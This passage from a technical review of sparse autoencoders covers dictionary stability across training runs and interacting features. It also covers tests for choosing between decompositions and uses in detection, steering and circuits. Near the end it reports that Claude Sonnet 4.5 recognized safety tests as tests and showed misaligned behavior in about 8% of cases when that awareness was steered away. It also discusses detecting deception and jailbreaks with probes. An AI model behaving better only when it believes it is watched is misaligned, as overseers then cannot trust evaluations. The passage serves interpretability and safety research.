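Nelson and colleagues tested whether a better SAE could make the codes agree too. A dictionary that is the same in every run doesn't guarantee this, as their impossibility theorem (Theorem 3.2) shows. They generated noise-free activations in 768 dimensions as sparse sums of 4,096 random directions, with both positive and negative coefficients, and compared four types of SAE:

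- An ordinary TopK SAE.
- AbsTopK, which keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values, so they can be negative.
- AbsTopK with a regularizer that discourages overlap among atoms likely to be active together.
- The same with a multistep encoder, which refines its code five times instead of computing it in one step.

They then trained the same types of dictionary on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time. In the table, "atoms" is the average cosine similarity between atoms after one-to-one matching, and "codes" is the overlap between the codes' supports.

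| SAE type | Synthetic: atoms | Synthetic: codes | Pythia: atoms | Pythia: codes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With regularizer | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With regularizer and multistep encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the multistep encoder raised agreement between runs to nearly perfect. Its typical error was about 3% of the activation's length, well above the limit of about 0.7% in Theorem 3.6, so near-perfect agreement is possible outside the range the theorem covers. On Pythia, the multistep SAE had the least consistent codes of the four SAEs, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. The results for DINOv2 were similar, with an overlap of 0.356 for the multistep encoder and 0.519 for plain TopK.

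Plain TopK SAEs did better on real activations from Pythia than on the synthetic data, partly because the synthetic features could be negative. A TopK SAE would have needed two opposite atoms for each of these features, but it had room for only one.

Nelson and colleagues also computed codes from the learned dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that adds one atom at a time. For AbsTopK on synthetic data, this raised the code overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the SAE's own encoder had been limiting the overlap. On Pythia, it lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. The simple encoder seems to produce similar codes in every run, while the more flexible method does not. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the encoder's limitations, and the dictionary may allow several good codes.

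### What could explain the gap

Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement on real activations comes mostly from optimization, though they say their dictionaries may have been too small. The loss has many local minima, and different seeds could lead to different ones. Paulo and Belrose give the same explanation. This explanation fits the early part of training, when more data makes the runs more similar.

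Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, provide a more direct test. They removed the encoder and computed the best sparse code for each activation by iterative optimization, both during training and afterward. They also refitted the coefficients to undo the shrinkage from the L1 penalty, and penalized atoms that were similar and active together. On synthetic data, the method recovered atoms and codes almost perfectly, even with 12,288 features in 768 dimensions and very unequal feature frequencies. On two vision models and two language models, runs agreed with an average cosine of 0.84 for atoms and an average correlation of 0.78 for codes. These scores were 1.9% and 13.3% higher, respectively, than those of the best existing method on each measure.

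Better codes therefore narrow the gap but don't close it. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts than the synthetic ones, have more unequal concept frequencies, or depart from sparse linear sums. Unequal frequencies alone seem unlikely to explain the gap unless they are much more extreme in real activations, since the method worked on synthetic data with unequal frequencies. Dense background activity or noise could also explain it, because the synthetic activations contained neither.

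Another result suggests that imperfect optimization doesn't fully explain the disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the atoms that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. If very different dictionaries fit about equally well, a better optimizer wouldn't necessarily lead every run to the same one. The multistep encoder's low error and poor agreement on Pythia suggest the same. Comparing the final losses of runs that disagree could help separate the two explanations. Large differences would suggest that some runs got stuck at worse solutions, while near-equal losses would suggest that the training objective doesn't determine the dictionary.

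### Agreement from a shared bias

In synthetic experiments by Choi and colleagues, agreement between runs correlated strongly with recovery of the true features, at 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for codes across methods and settings. But their data were sparse sums of independently selected features, which matches the assumptions behind SAEs. When features are correlated, every run can learn the same wrong atoms, as in the earlier example where no atom represented "star" alone.

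The training objective can also make runs agree. For nested features such as "dog" and "labrador", TopK does not determine the direction of the "labrador" atom, so different runs may learn different directions, while an L1 penalty favors one direction. The high stability of L1 autoencoders might therefore partly reflect the penalty's bias toward the same solutions in every run, which Dorrell's optimality conditions describe.

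*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) increased agreement between runs by adding a small penalty on the SAE's squared weights. For TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M, the share of live atoms found in all three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with the penalty, roughly 90% of atoms died during training. With 40 active atoms per input, one regularized SAE had 1,699 live atoms, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. The number of shared atoms therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE of the smaller size would learn similar atoms, but they didn't test this.

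Duplicates can also raise agreement. In an ablation by Choi and colleagues on the vision model CLIP, removing the similarity penalty from the full method raised the average cosine from 0.78 to 0.85. It also raised the number of duplicate atoms from one to 5,564, out of 12,288.

The archetypal SAEs mentioned earlier, which build each atom as a weighted average of fixed cluster centers, agreed across runs because the runs shared a starting point. When Brzozowski and Chung started the runs independently on Pythia-160M, these SAEs were less stable than an ordinary TopK SAE. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance from an atom to its nearest counterpart in another run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for the TopK SAE. They also point out that activations often lie far from the origin, so even unrelated atoms near the data's average can have similar directions. Subtracting the average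 from the activations reduced the mean cosine similarity between cluster centers from 0.36 to almost zero.

To test whether the training procedure would produce agreement on any activations, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of thresholds, few atoms were stable and most were unstable. The agreement on the trained GPT-2 must therefore depend on something that the network learned. Interpretability scores would not have revealed this difference, because automatic descriptions of atoms from the random network could still score highly. But the control can't rule out a bias that appears only when the activations have learned structure. If a trained network represents "coffee" and "star" in a way that favors a composed atom, every run can find that atom, even though runs on a random network mostly disagree.

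### Whether interactions cause the disagreement

None of these studies isolates interactions as a cause of disagreement between runs. Song, Choi, Nelson, Gerasimov and their colleagues all used synthetic data in which features combine only by addition. In a trained network, nobody can remove the interactions without also changing the frequencies, correlations or number of features.

The known patterns of instability don't help much either, because they fit several explanations. An atom for the product of two features tends to be rare, but rare atoms are less stable whether or not they represent a product. Having more active features creates many more pairs that could interact, but it also makes the uniqueness conditions harder to meet when features only add. The descriptions of unstable atoms mostly concern spelling, which is weak evidence against interactions between high-level concepts.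 But an atom for "Tro" at the start of a word could still represent a combination of simpler features.

Training runs can also agree when features interact. Every run could learn the composed atom for "coffee" and "star" if the features are on/off, but the runs might agree only on the subspace if the strengths vary continuously. One could test both predictions by generating activations from the pair model with the supports and strengths fixed, increasing the length of $b_{12}$ from zero, and training dictionaries from several seeds at each length.

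## Tests that can tell equally accurate decompositions apart

Reconstruction error can't distinguish two decompositions that fit the same activations exactly, and independent training runs can agree on the wrong one. Evidence for choosing between them can come from varying concepts in the input, predicting new combinations, editing activations, reading the network's weights, or testing the method on data with known features. Each test has its own assumptions and excludes only some of the alternatives.

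### Varying two concepts separately

A factorial experiment varies two factors independently. For "coffee" and "star", it takes four prompts that are alike in other respects: one with neither concept, one with each concept alone and one with both. If $x_{10}$ is the activation with only "coffee", and so on, the interaction contrast is

$$x_{11}-x_{10}-x_{01}+x_{00}.$$

In the pair model, if both features switch between 0 and 1 and all others stay the same, every term in the contrast cancels except $b_{12}$. If the two strengths instead change by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the contrast is $\delta_1\delta_2b_{12}$. This holds for any choice of zero point, so the contrast avoids the earlier problem that the size of the interaction term depends on that choice.

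A nonzero contrast excludes any description in which the activation is one function of "coffee" plus another function of "star". It can't exclude an additive dictionary with a third atom, because a "Starbucks" feature that turns on only in the fourth prompt gives the same contrast as a product of "coffee" and "star". It also doesn't show that the network itself uses "coffee" and "star". The experimenter chose those two concepts, and an experiment that varied $u$ and $v$ from the rotated pair would find no interaction in the same activations.

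Houghton and colleagues use a closely related interaction term, $\gamma$, for words that are both nouns and verbs. In a table with two words and two classes, each $\gamma$ is plus or minus a quarter of the contrast.

The contrast also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a response is 1 with neither concept, 2 with "coffee" alone, 3 with "star" alone and 6 with both. The contrast is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. After taking logarithms, it is log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0. This is because "coffee" doubles the response and "star" triples it, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

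The same choice arises for a network's output. If the log-odds of a next token are −4 with neither concept present, −2 with either one and 0 with both, there is no interaction in log-odds. The corresponding probabilities are 1.8%, 11.9%, 11.9% and 50%, which give a contrast of 28 percentage points.

A linear change of coordinates can't create or remove an interaction in activations, but normalization can. Most language models rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. If the baseline is $(0,0,1)$, "coffee" adds $(1,0,0)$ and "star" adds $(0,1,0)$, the contrast is zero. Rescaling all four activations to length 1 changes it to about $(-0.13,\,-0.13,\,0.16)$.

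Some interactions exist on every scale. An increasing transformation can make a two-by-two table of responses additive if each concept always raises the response, but not if "coffee" raises the response without "star" and lowers it with "star". Suppose a model answers whether a fruit is a given color. Changing "yellow" to "red" makes "Yes" less likely for a banana and more likely for a strawberry, so fruit and color must interact whether one measures probabilities or log-odds.

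### Predicting combinations left out of training

Another test is to remove every text in which certain pairs of features are both active, train a dictionary on the rest, and measure its error on the removed texts. An SAE can't derive the atom for a new combination from the atoms for its parts, so composed atoms can't help, and the separate atoms for the parts don't include the interaction vector. These texts might be hard to reconstruct for other reasons, so the baseline is an SAE trained with the pairs included.

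A pair model with a separate vector for each pair does no better, because it can't learn the vectors for the missing pairs. To predict a new pair, a model needs structure that pairs share. Suppose each interaction vector is the product of a number for the adjective, a number for the noun and a common direction $c$. If the interaction is $2c$ for "black coffee", $4c$ for "black tea" and $3c$ for "green coffee", it must be $6c$ for "green tea". An additive model predicts zero interaction. PolySAE makes a more flexible version of this assumption, in which pairs share interaction directions.

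A correct prediction would be evidence against composed atoms with unrelated directions, because nothing would make those directions follow the pattern. A wrong prediction is harder to interpret, because the model's shared structure may be wrong or the network may store "green tea" as a separate feature.

For a pair that did occur in training, one can instead leave out certain combinations of strengths. Earlier theorems give conditions under which a decoder's form determines the activations for these combinations. This test can sometimes distinguish even the rotated pair from the multiplying pair. Suppose, as before, that the two strengths never add up to more than 3 in training and the test input has strengths $(3,3)$. On the saddle, the multiplying pair predicts $(3,3,9)$. For the rotated pair, the test input has $u=3$, while $u$ never exceeded 1.5 in training. The rotated pair makes no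 prediction there if its curves can have any shape, but if they have to be quadratic, it also predicts $(3,3,9)$ and the test can't exclude it.

### Changing concepts in paired inputs

Causal representation learning studies when one can recover the variables that generated some data, often using interventions on those variables. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies results from this field to language models. The field's theorems typically require observations under several different interventions.

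Paired inputs are one source of such variation. Suppose two texts differ in only a few concepts, and the decoder is linear, with $x=Az$. Then

$$x'-x=A(z'-z),$$

so the difference between the activations is a sparse sum of feature directions, even if each activation has many active features. The theorems about sparse dictionaries then apply to the differences, with $k$ now the number of features that changed. Two activations with 40 active features each might differ in only one or two.

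Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from such pairs without labels for the concepts that changed. If the changes are diverse enough, the method provably recovers the varied concepts up to order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

Preferring few changes can also help when features multiply. The table shows what happens on the saddle when "coffee" rises from 2 to 3 and "star" stays at 1, so the activation moves from $(2,1,2)$ to $(3,1,3)$.

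| Description | Before | After | Entries that change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiplying pair | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 |
| Rotated pair | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Three atoms, with a correction atom | (2, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 3) | 2 |

The multiplying pair needs the fewest changes. The criterion also works in the earlier example, where "coffee" acts as a gain on "star" and reconstruction can't tell the decompositions apart. When "coffee" rises from 2 to 3 and "star" stays at 3, both entries of the additive code change, from $(2,9)$ to $(3,12)$.

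This reasoning assumes that the edit to the text changes only one underlying feature. If mentioning coffee makes the network activate "star" more strongly, two features change, and an additive description could be correct. The criterion can't distinguish this kind of influence from an interaction in the decoder.

Products also complicate the theorem for linear decoders. If "coffee" changes by $\delta$, the activation changes by

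$$\delta\Big(d_1+\sum_{j>1}z_jb_{1j}\Big),$$

which depends on the other active features. This suggests a simple check. If one makes the same change in many contexts and "coffee" only adds, all the differences are parallel. If they span several dimensions, then either "coffee" interacts with its context or the edit changes more than "coffee".

### Editing activations

Researchers can also edit an activation directly and measure the effect on the output. The output depends only on the activation, not its decomposition, so adding a given vector has the same effect under every dictionary, and only the interpretation of the edit differs.

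For example, adding $d_1$ to the saddle activation $(2,1,2)$ gives $(3,1,2)$. In the three-atom dictionary, this raises "coffee" from 2 to 3. In the multiplying pair, no strengths produce $(3,1,2)$, because raising "coffee" to 3 would give $(3,1,3)$. One could compare the outputs from $(3,1,2)$ and $(3,1,3)$ with the output for a real input in which only "coffee" is stronger. If $(3,1,3)$ matches better, an edit that leaves the product unchanged is a poor model of strengthening "coffee".

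Common interventions support narrower conclusions than researchers sometimes draw. Activation patching replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input. Joshi and colleagues explain that a successful patch shows that changing this part is enough to shift the output on average. It doesn't show that the part is necessary, or that no other pathway has the same effect. Steering, which adds a multiple of a vector to an activation, shows that the vector can control a behavior, but the vector may mix several concepts. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

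Successful edits are also weak evidence that SAE training found the right atoms. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions that kept some weights at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. However, the atoms in one restricted version can still learn a good deal, because each only has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start.

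### Alignment maps that are too flexible

Causal abstraction uses a stricter kind of intervention to test a whole hypothesis about how the network computes its output. Researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate variables and look for a map $\phi$ from activations to those variables. They run the network on two inputs, swap the part of $\phi(x)$ that represents one variable, map the result back to an activation, and let the network continue. The test succeeds if the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

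On the saddle, a linear map isn't enough. Swapping a "coffee" strength of 3 into $(2,1,2)$ gives $(3,1,2)$, with the old product. The nonlinear map

$$\phi(x)=(x_1,\;x_2,\;x_3-x_1x_2)$$

solves this. It sends $(2,1,2)$ to $(2,1,0)$, the swap gives $(3,1,0)$, and the inverse map returns $(3,1,3)$. Features that multiply can therefore require nonlinear maps.

But if any invertible map is allowed, the test no longer excludes anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that one can then align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

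- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

This is because a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. Each input can be identified from its activation, so the map can assign that activation the algorithm's values for the input. It can also send every swapped combination of values to an activation that gives the desired output. The map, rather than the network, then carries out the algorithm. This resembles the Darmois construction, which produces independent features from almost any data.

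The theorem doesn't guarantee that one can learn such a map from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues found that this is possible in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Randomly initialized Pythia models can't do this task, but nonlinear maps aligned an algorithm for it perfectly with these models, including on test examples. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters.

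Flexible maps don't always succeed in practice. In a smaller network trained to compare pairs of vectors, an algorithm that only copies the first vector stayed near 50% accuracy with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

A useful test for interactions therefore needs a map, such as a quadratic one, that can represent products of features but is too simple to solve the task on its own. Fitting the same kind of map to a random network would show whether it is simple enough.

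### Reading multiplication from the weights

Activations alone can't show whether a third direction comes from a product or from a separate feature, but the weights of earlier layers can show how the network computed it. Transformers multiply activations together in their attention scores and gated layers.

An attention head moves information from one token to another. For each pair of tokens, it computes a score that helps determine how much information to move. The score is the inner product of a linear readout at the receiving token (the query) and another at the source token (the key). Let $\hat z_i$ and $\hat z_j'$ be the SAE codes at the two tokens. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives, the score can then be written as

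$$\sum_{i,j}\hat z_i\hat z_j'\,s_{ij}+\text{remaining terms},$$

where $s_{ij}$ depends only on the atoms and the head's weights. The remaining terms come from offsets and reconstruction errors.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used this expansion to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether the color of a banana is yellow. They found one group of heads that responds to matching properties and another that responds to mismatches, although they had expected the model to recall the banana's color and compare it with the stated one. The product of "yellow" and "banana" features raised the scores of the first group and lowered those of the second. Replacing "yellow" with "red" reversed these effects. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only in the query inputs to these heads, changed the answer from "Yes"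 to "No".

Together, the weights and interventions are good evidence that the color and the fruit interact in these heads instead of contributing separately to the scores. They don't fully explain where the heads attend, because a higher score for one token reduces the attention to the others, as Kamath and colleagues point out.

The expansion also doesn't determine which features are the right ones, since it is exact for any dictionary once the error terms are included. In a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues found two separate matches, one for the name "Mary" and one for names of aunts and uncles, with little contribution from products across the two. That seems to support their labels. But suppose two matches are equally strong, so that the score is $z_1z_1'+z_2z_2'$. With $w_1=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $w_2=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ at both tokens,

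$$z_1z_1'+z_2z_2'=w_1w_1'+w_2w_2'.$$

The mixed features have no cross terms either, because cross terms appear after this mixing only if the two matches differ in strength. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes related methods that look for matching features by learning a sparse mask or by decomposing the weight matrices directly.

Gated layers multiply readouts of the same activation:

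$$P\big[(Wx)\odot\sigma(Vx)\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $P$, $W$ and $V$ are weight matrices. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), one version called SwiGLU is standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Without $\sigma$, the layer is bilinear, and each output is an exact sum of products of pairs of inputs. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that no such exact table of interactions exists when $\sigma$ is nonlinear. Researchers who want one have to train a bilinear model from scratch.

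In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of a layer in a six-layer model of children's stories. They then used the layer's weights to calculate how pairs of input features activate each output feature. One output feature promotes positive words after a negation such as "not". For that feature, negation features interacted strongly with features that promote negative words, but neither kind had much effect alone, so the layer computes something like a logical AND.

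The exact weights still allow two descriptions, because a product of two perpendicular readouts is also a difference of two squares, $z_1z_2=u^2-v^2$. When Pearce and colleagues decomposed the output feature's weights into independent squared terms, they found one large positive coefficient, 0.62, and one large negative coefficient, −0.66, as expected for a single product. These two terms alone correlated at 0.66 with the feature's activity. The weights show what function the layer computes, but the choice of "negation" and "negative sentiment" over their sum and difference comes from the SAE, which is trained to produce sparse codes. Pearce and colleagues also say they picked this example by hand.

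Even so, weights can rule out a decomposition that activations can't. If a layer computes the "Starbucks" direction from "coffee" and "star", that direction isn't an independent third feature, although later layers may use it like any other feature. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers whose attention also has no other nonlinear functions, so this analysis could extend to whole networks. Such models reportedly perform about as well as standard transformers on language tasks.

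### Data with known features

On synthetic data, researchers can compare the learned dictionary with the true features. Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench for this purpose, and Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) added correlations and hierarchies among features.

| Test | True features | Dimensions | Average active features | SAE atoms |
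|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear Representation Bench | 1,000 | 768 | about 10 | 16,000 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 3,200 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 4,096 |

On the Linear Representation Bench, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders each recovered about 85% of the features at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered none, and the cosine similarity of their best matches averaged 0.21 and 0.24, respectively.

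Korznikov and colleagues found that when all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three of 3,200 at a threshold of 0.8. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, every type of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them frequent ones. A method's success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another. The Linear Representation Bench has only 1.3 features per dimension, compared with 32 in this test.

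On SynthSAEBench, the best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting when their matched features were active. Supervised linear classifiers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so most of the information was available to a linear readout. The SAEs that choose their atoms one at a time had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. As the overlap between features increased, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well.

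Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis that features are linear directions. Their results show that SAEs can fail without any interaction in the decoder. But the synthetic data contain no interaction vectors, so the results can't show that interactions are unimportant in real networks.

SynthSAEBench does include one kind of multiplication. A "golden retriever" feature, for instance, becomes stronger when its parent "dog" does:

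$$z_{\text{child}}\leftarrow z_{\text{child}}\,\frac{z_{\text{parent}}}{\text{average }z_{\text{parent}}}.$$

This resembles the earlier gain example, but the benchmark treats the multiplied strength as the true one, and its recovery scores compare only directions and which features are active. An SAE can therefore get a perfect score without separating the child's own strength from its parent's.

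None of these three tests includes products of feature strengths that add a new direction. A benchmark for interactions could generate one dataset with the term $z_1z_2b_{12}$ and another in which a third feature, with its own independent strength, adds $b_{12}$ whenever the first two are active. A good method should report an interaction only in the first dataset. The strengths would have to vary, because the two datasets would be identical if the features were only on or off.

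## What detection, steering and circuit analysis require of a dictionary

A dictionary that doesn't match a network's features can still be good enough for some tasks. Detecting a concept requires a readout that tracks it. Steering also requires knowing what an edit does in different contexts. Circuit analysis depends most on having the right dictionary, because it treats the atoms as the parts of the computation.

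### Detecting a concept

Detection with a linear probe doesn't require a dictionary. If two dictionaries both reconstruct the activations well, the same probe works on either reconstruction, even if no atom in one resembles an atom in the other. So the reproducible subspaces that unstable atoms span may be enough for detection.

A composed atom doesn't prevent detection either, as long as the detector can use several atoms. Suppose a dictionary has on/off atoms for "only coffee", "only star" and "both". No single atom means "coffee", but the codes for "only coffee" and "both" sum to 1 exactly when "coffee" is on. If half of the inputs with "coffee" also contain "star", a detector that uses just the "only coffee" atom misses that half.

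In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE atoms with linear probes on the language model Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples to recognize prompts with harmful intent, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, including new jailbreaks (text added to a prompt to get around a model's refusals). They expected a classifier that used only a few atoms to generalize better, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

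On the new prompts, a linear probe on the raw activations ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one with probability 0.999. The best single SAE atom couldn't fit even the training data. Combinations of about 20 atoms could fit it, but they did worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the raw activations, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. Some of the information the probe needed was therefore in the reconstruction error, so no choice of atoms could recover it.

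Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a wide range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They found that SAE-based classifiers sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve performance. Their earlier results had been more favorable. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they also warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks.

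Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the DeepMind experiment shows about SAEs. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make classifiers that use few atoms generalize better, because that depends on whether the label is a simple function of a few concepts. This is a fair objection to the comparison with sparse classifiers, but it doesn't affect the comparison between probes on raw activations and probes on reconstructions, because both could use every direction available to them.

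### When no atom is active

Showing that a concept is absent is much harder. Paulo and Belrose describe an early hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and then check, for instance, that the model will never lie. Someone might then argue that an answer is honest because no "deception" atom was active.

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are deceptive, and that an atom is active on half of these and on nothing else. An answer is certainly deceptive if the atom is active, but inactivity is only weak evidence that an answer isn't deceptive, since it lowers the probability of deception from 1% to about 0.5%.

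An atom can miss this many cases for several reasons. The dictionary may have separate atoms for lies about money and lies about health, so that the "deception" atom covers only the remaining cases. It may have a composed atom for "deception in a negotiation", whose label mentions only the negotiation. The direction may also be in the reconstruction error, or it may not have been learned in that training run, since even interpretable atoms often appear in only some runs.

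If deception changes how other features combine, it could appear mainly in interaction vectors. An additive dictionary might then represent it as many small corrections to other concepts, none of which looks like deception.

Testing a detector on known cases measures how often it misses. If it catches all of 300 independent examples, one can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of cases of that kind. This works for single atoms, groups of atoms and linear probes, and it doesn't require a unique dictionary. But it doesn't measure how often the detector misses kinds of deception that the examples don't cover, and catching those was the reason for wanting a complete list of features.

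### How interactions change the effect of steering

In the pair model, one more unit of "coffee" moves the activation by $d_1+z_2b_{12}$, so the direction and size of the effect can both depend on "star". As a two-dimensional example, let $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $b_{12}=(-0.5,\,0.5)$.

| Strength of "star" | Effect of one more unit of "coffee" | Angle to $d_1$ | Distance from $d_1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
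| 0 | (1, 0) | 0° | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 45° | 0.71 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 90° | 1.41 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | 117° | 2.83 |

Suppose a later layer uses the first coordinate to predict words about drinks. More "coffee" then makes these words more likely when "star" is weak, has no effect on them when "star" has strength 2, and makes them less likely when "star" is stronger. Adding $d_1$ makes them more likely in all three cases.

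Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the edit. Someone who only wants more words about drinks can add $d_1$ and check the output, but in most contexts the result will differ from what the network would do if "coffee" were stronger.

Because $b_{12}$ lies in the plane of $d_1$ and $d_2$, an additive dictionary can fit these activations exactly, so the problem does not show up in the reconstruction error.

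The usual way to steer with an SAE can't adapt to the context either. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set the code of one atom $a_f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$ and keep the reconstruction error unchanged. This turns the activation into

$$x+(\alpha-\hat z_f)\,a_f.$$

The size of the edit depends on the atom's current code, but its direction is always that of $a_f$.

A common alternative to SAE steering, subtracting the average activation without a concept from the average with it, has the same problem. If "coffee" is on or off independently of "star", this gives $d_1+m\,b_{12}$, where $m$ is the average strength of "star". If "star" has strength 0 in half of the contexts and 2 in the other half, the result is $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The true effect of "coffee" is $(1,0)$ in the first half and $(0,1)$ in the second, so the result is 45° off in both. A pair of prompts that differ only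 in "coffee" would give the right vector, but only for contexts where "star" has the same strength as in the pair.

An interaction-aware edit would add $d_1+z_2b_{12}$, using the value of $z_2$ in each context. This requires both the right features and their interaction vectors. PolySAE's steering test didn't include the $z_2b_{12}$ term.

### SAE steering against simpler methods

*RealControlBench* (2026) includes several simple ways to obtain a steering vector: the difference between average activations, the leading principal component of such differences, and the weight vector of a linear probe. Steering with any of these vectors adds a fixed direction to the activations, so interactions affect it as much as they affect steering with SAE atoms. With prompting, the network computes any interactions itself.

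In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in a given concept, such as baseball. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer that omits the concept gets zero. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and prompting worked best.

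Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this result understates what SAEs can do, partly because the atoms were poorly labeled. They matched atoms in Gemma 2 9B with tags that users had assigned to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also chose a separate steering strength for each atom, while AxBench had used one strength for all. With these changes, SAE steering still did worse than prompting but nearly as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights.

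The improvement shows that SAEs contain some atoms that steer well. But Jørgensen and Hansen filtered the atoms with a score that predicts how well they steer, and kept the 50 best matches between atoms and tags. A user who needs to steer a particular concept may not find a good atom for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that the comparison with prompting may be unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

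Anthropic's safety evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided a more practical test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model showed no misaligned behavior in the existing tests, largely because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic subtracted a vector for this awareness, the model showed misaligned behavior in about 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE atoms did no better.

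SAE-like dictionaries have also had successes. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two answer choices each. The model answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1% when the prompt included a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. Weakening one dictionary feature related to refusal raised accuracy to 93%.

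In this example, Goel and colleagues found that the refusal feature at one token interacted with "harm detection" features at others to lower attention to the correct answer. A fixed edit still worked well, perhaps because all the questions had the same format and the same kind of harmful context. The experiment doesn't show whether the edit would work as well with other formats or contexts.

### Circuits inherit the choice of dictionary

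A circuit is a part of a network that accounts for some behavior, and it is usually drawn as a graph. When researchers build a circuit from a dictionary, the nodes are atoms and the edges are the atoms' effects on each other. A different dictionary that fits the activations equally well gives different nodes, and therefore a different circuit.

In the saddle activation $(2,1,2)$, "coffee" is 2 and "star" is 1. Suppose the output is the third coordinate. With the multiplying pair, the output is the product of the two features, so removing "coffee" changes it from 2 to 0. With three atoms, only the correction atom feeds into the output, so removing "coffee" does not change it. With the rotated pair, $u$ contributes 2.25 and $v$ contributes −0.25, and there is no "coffee" node to remove.

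Removing "coffee" gives $(0,1,0)$ in the first circuit and $(0,1,2)$ in the second, so experiments on the network would confirm both effects.

Circuits can be ambiguous even when the nodes are fixed in advance. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits.

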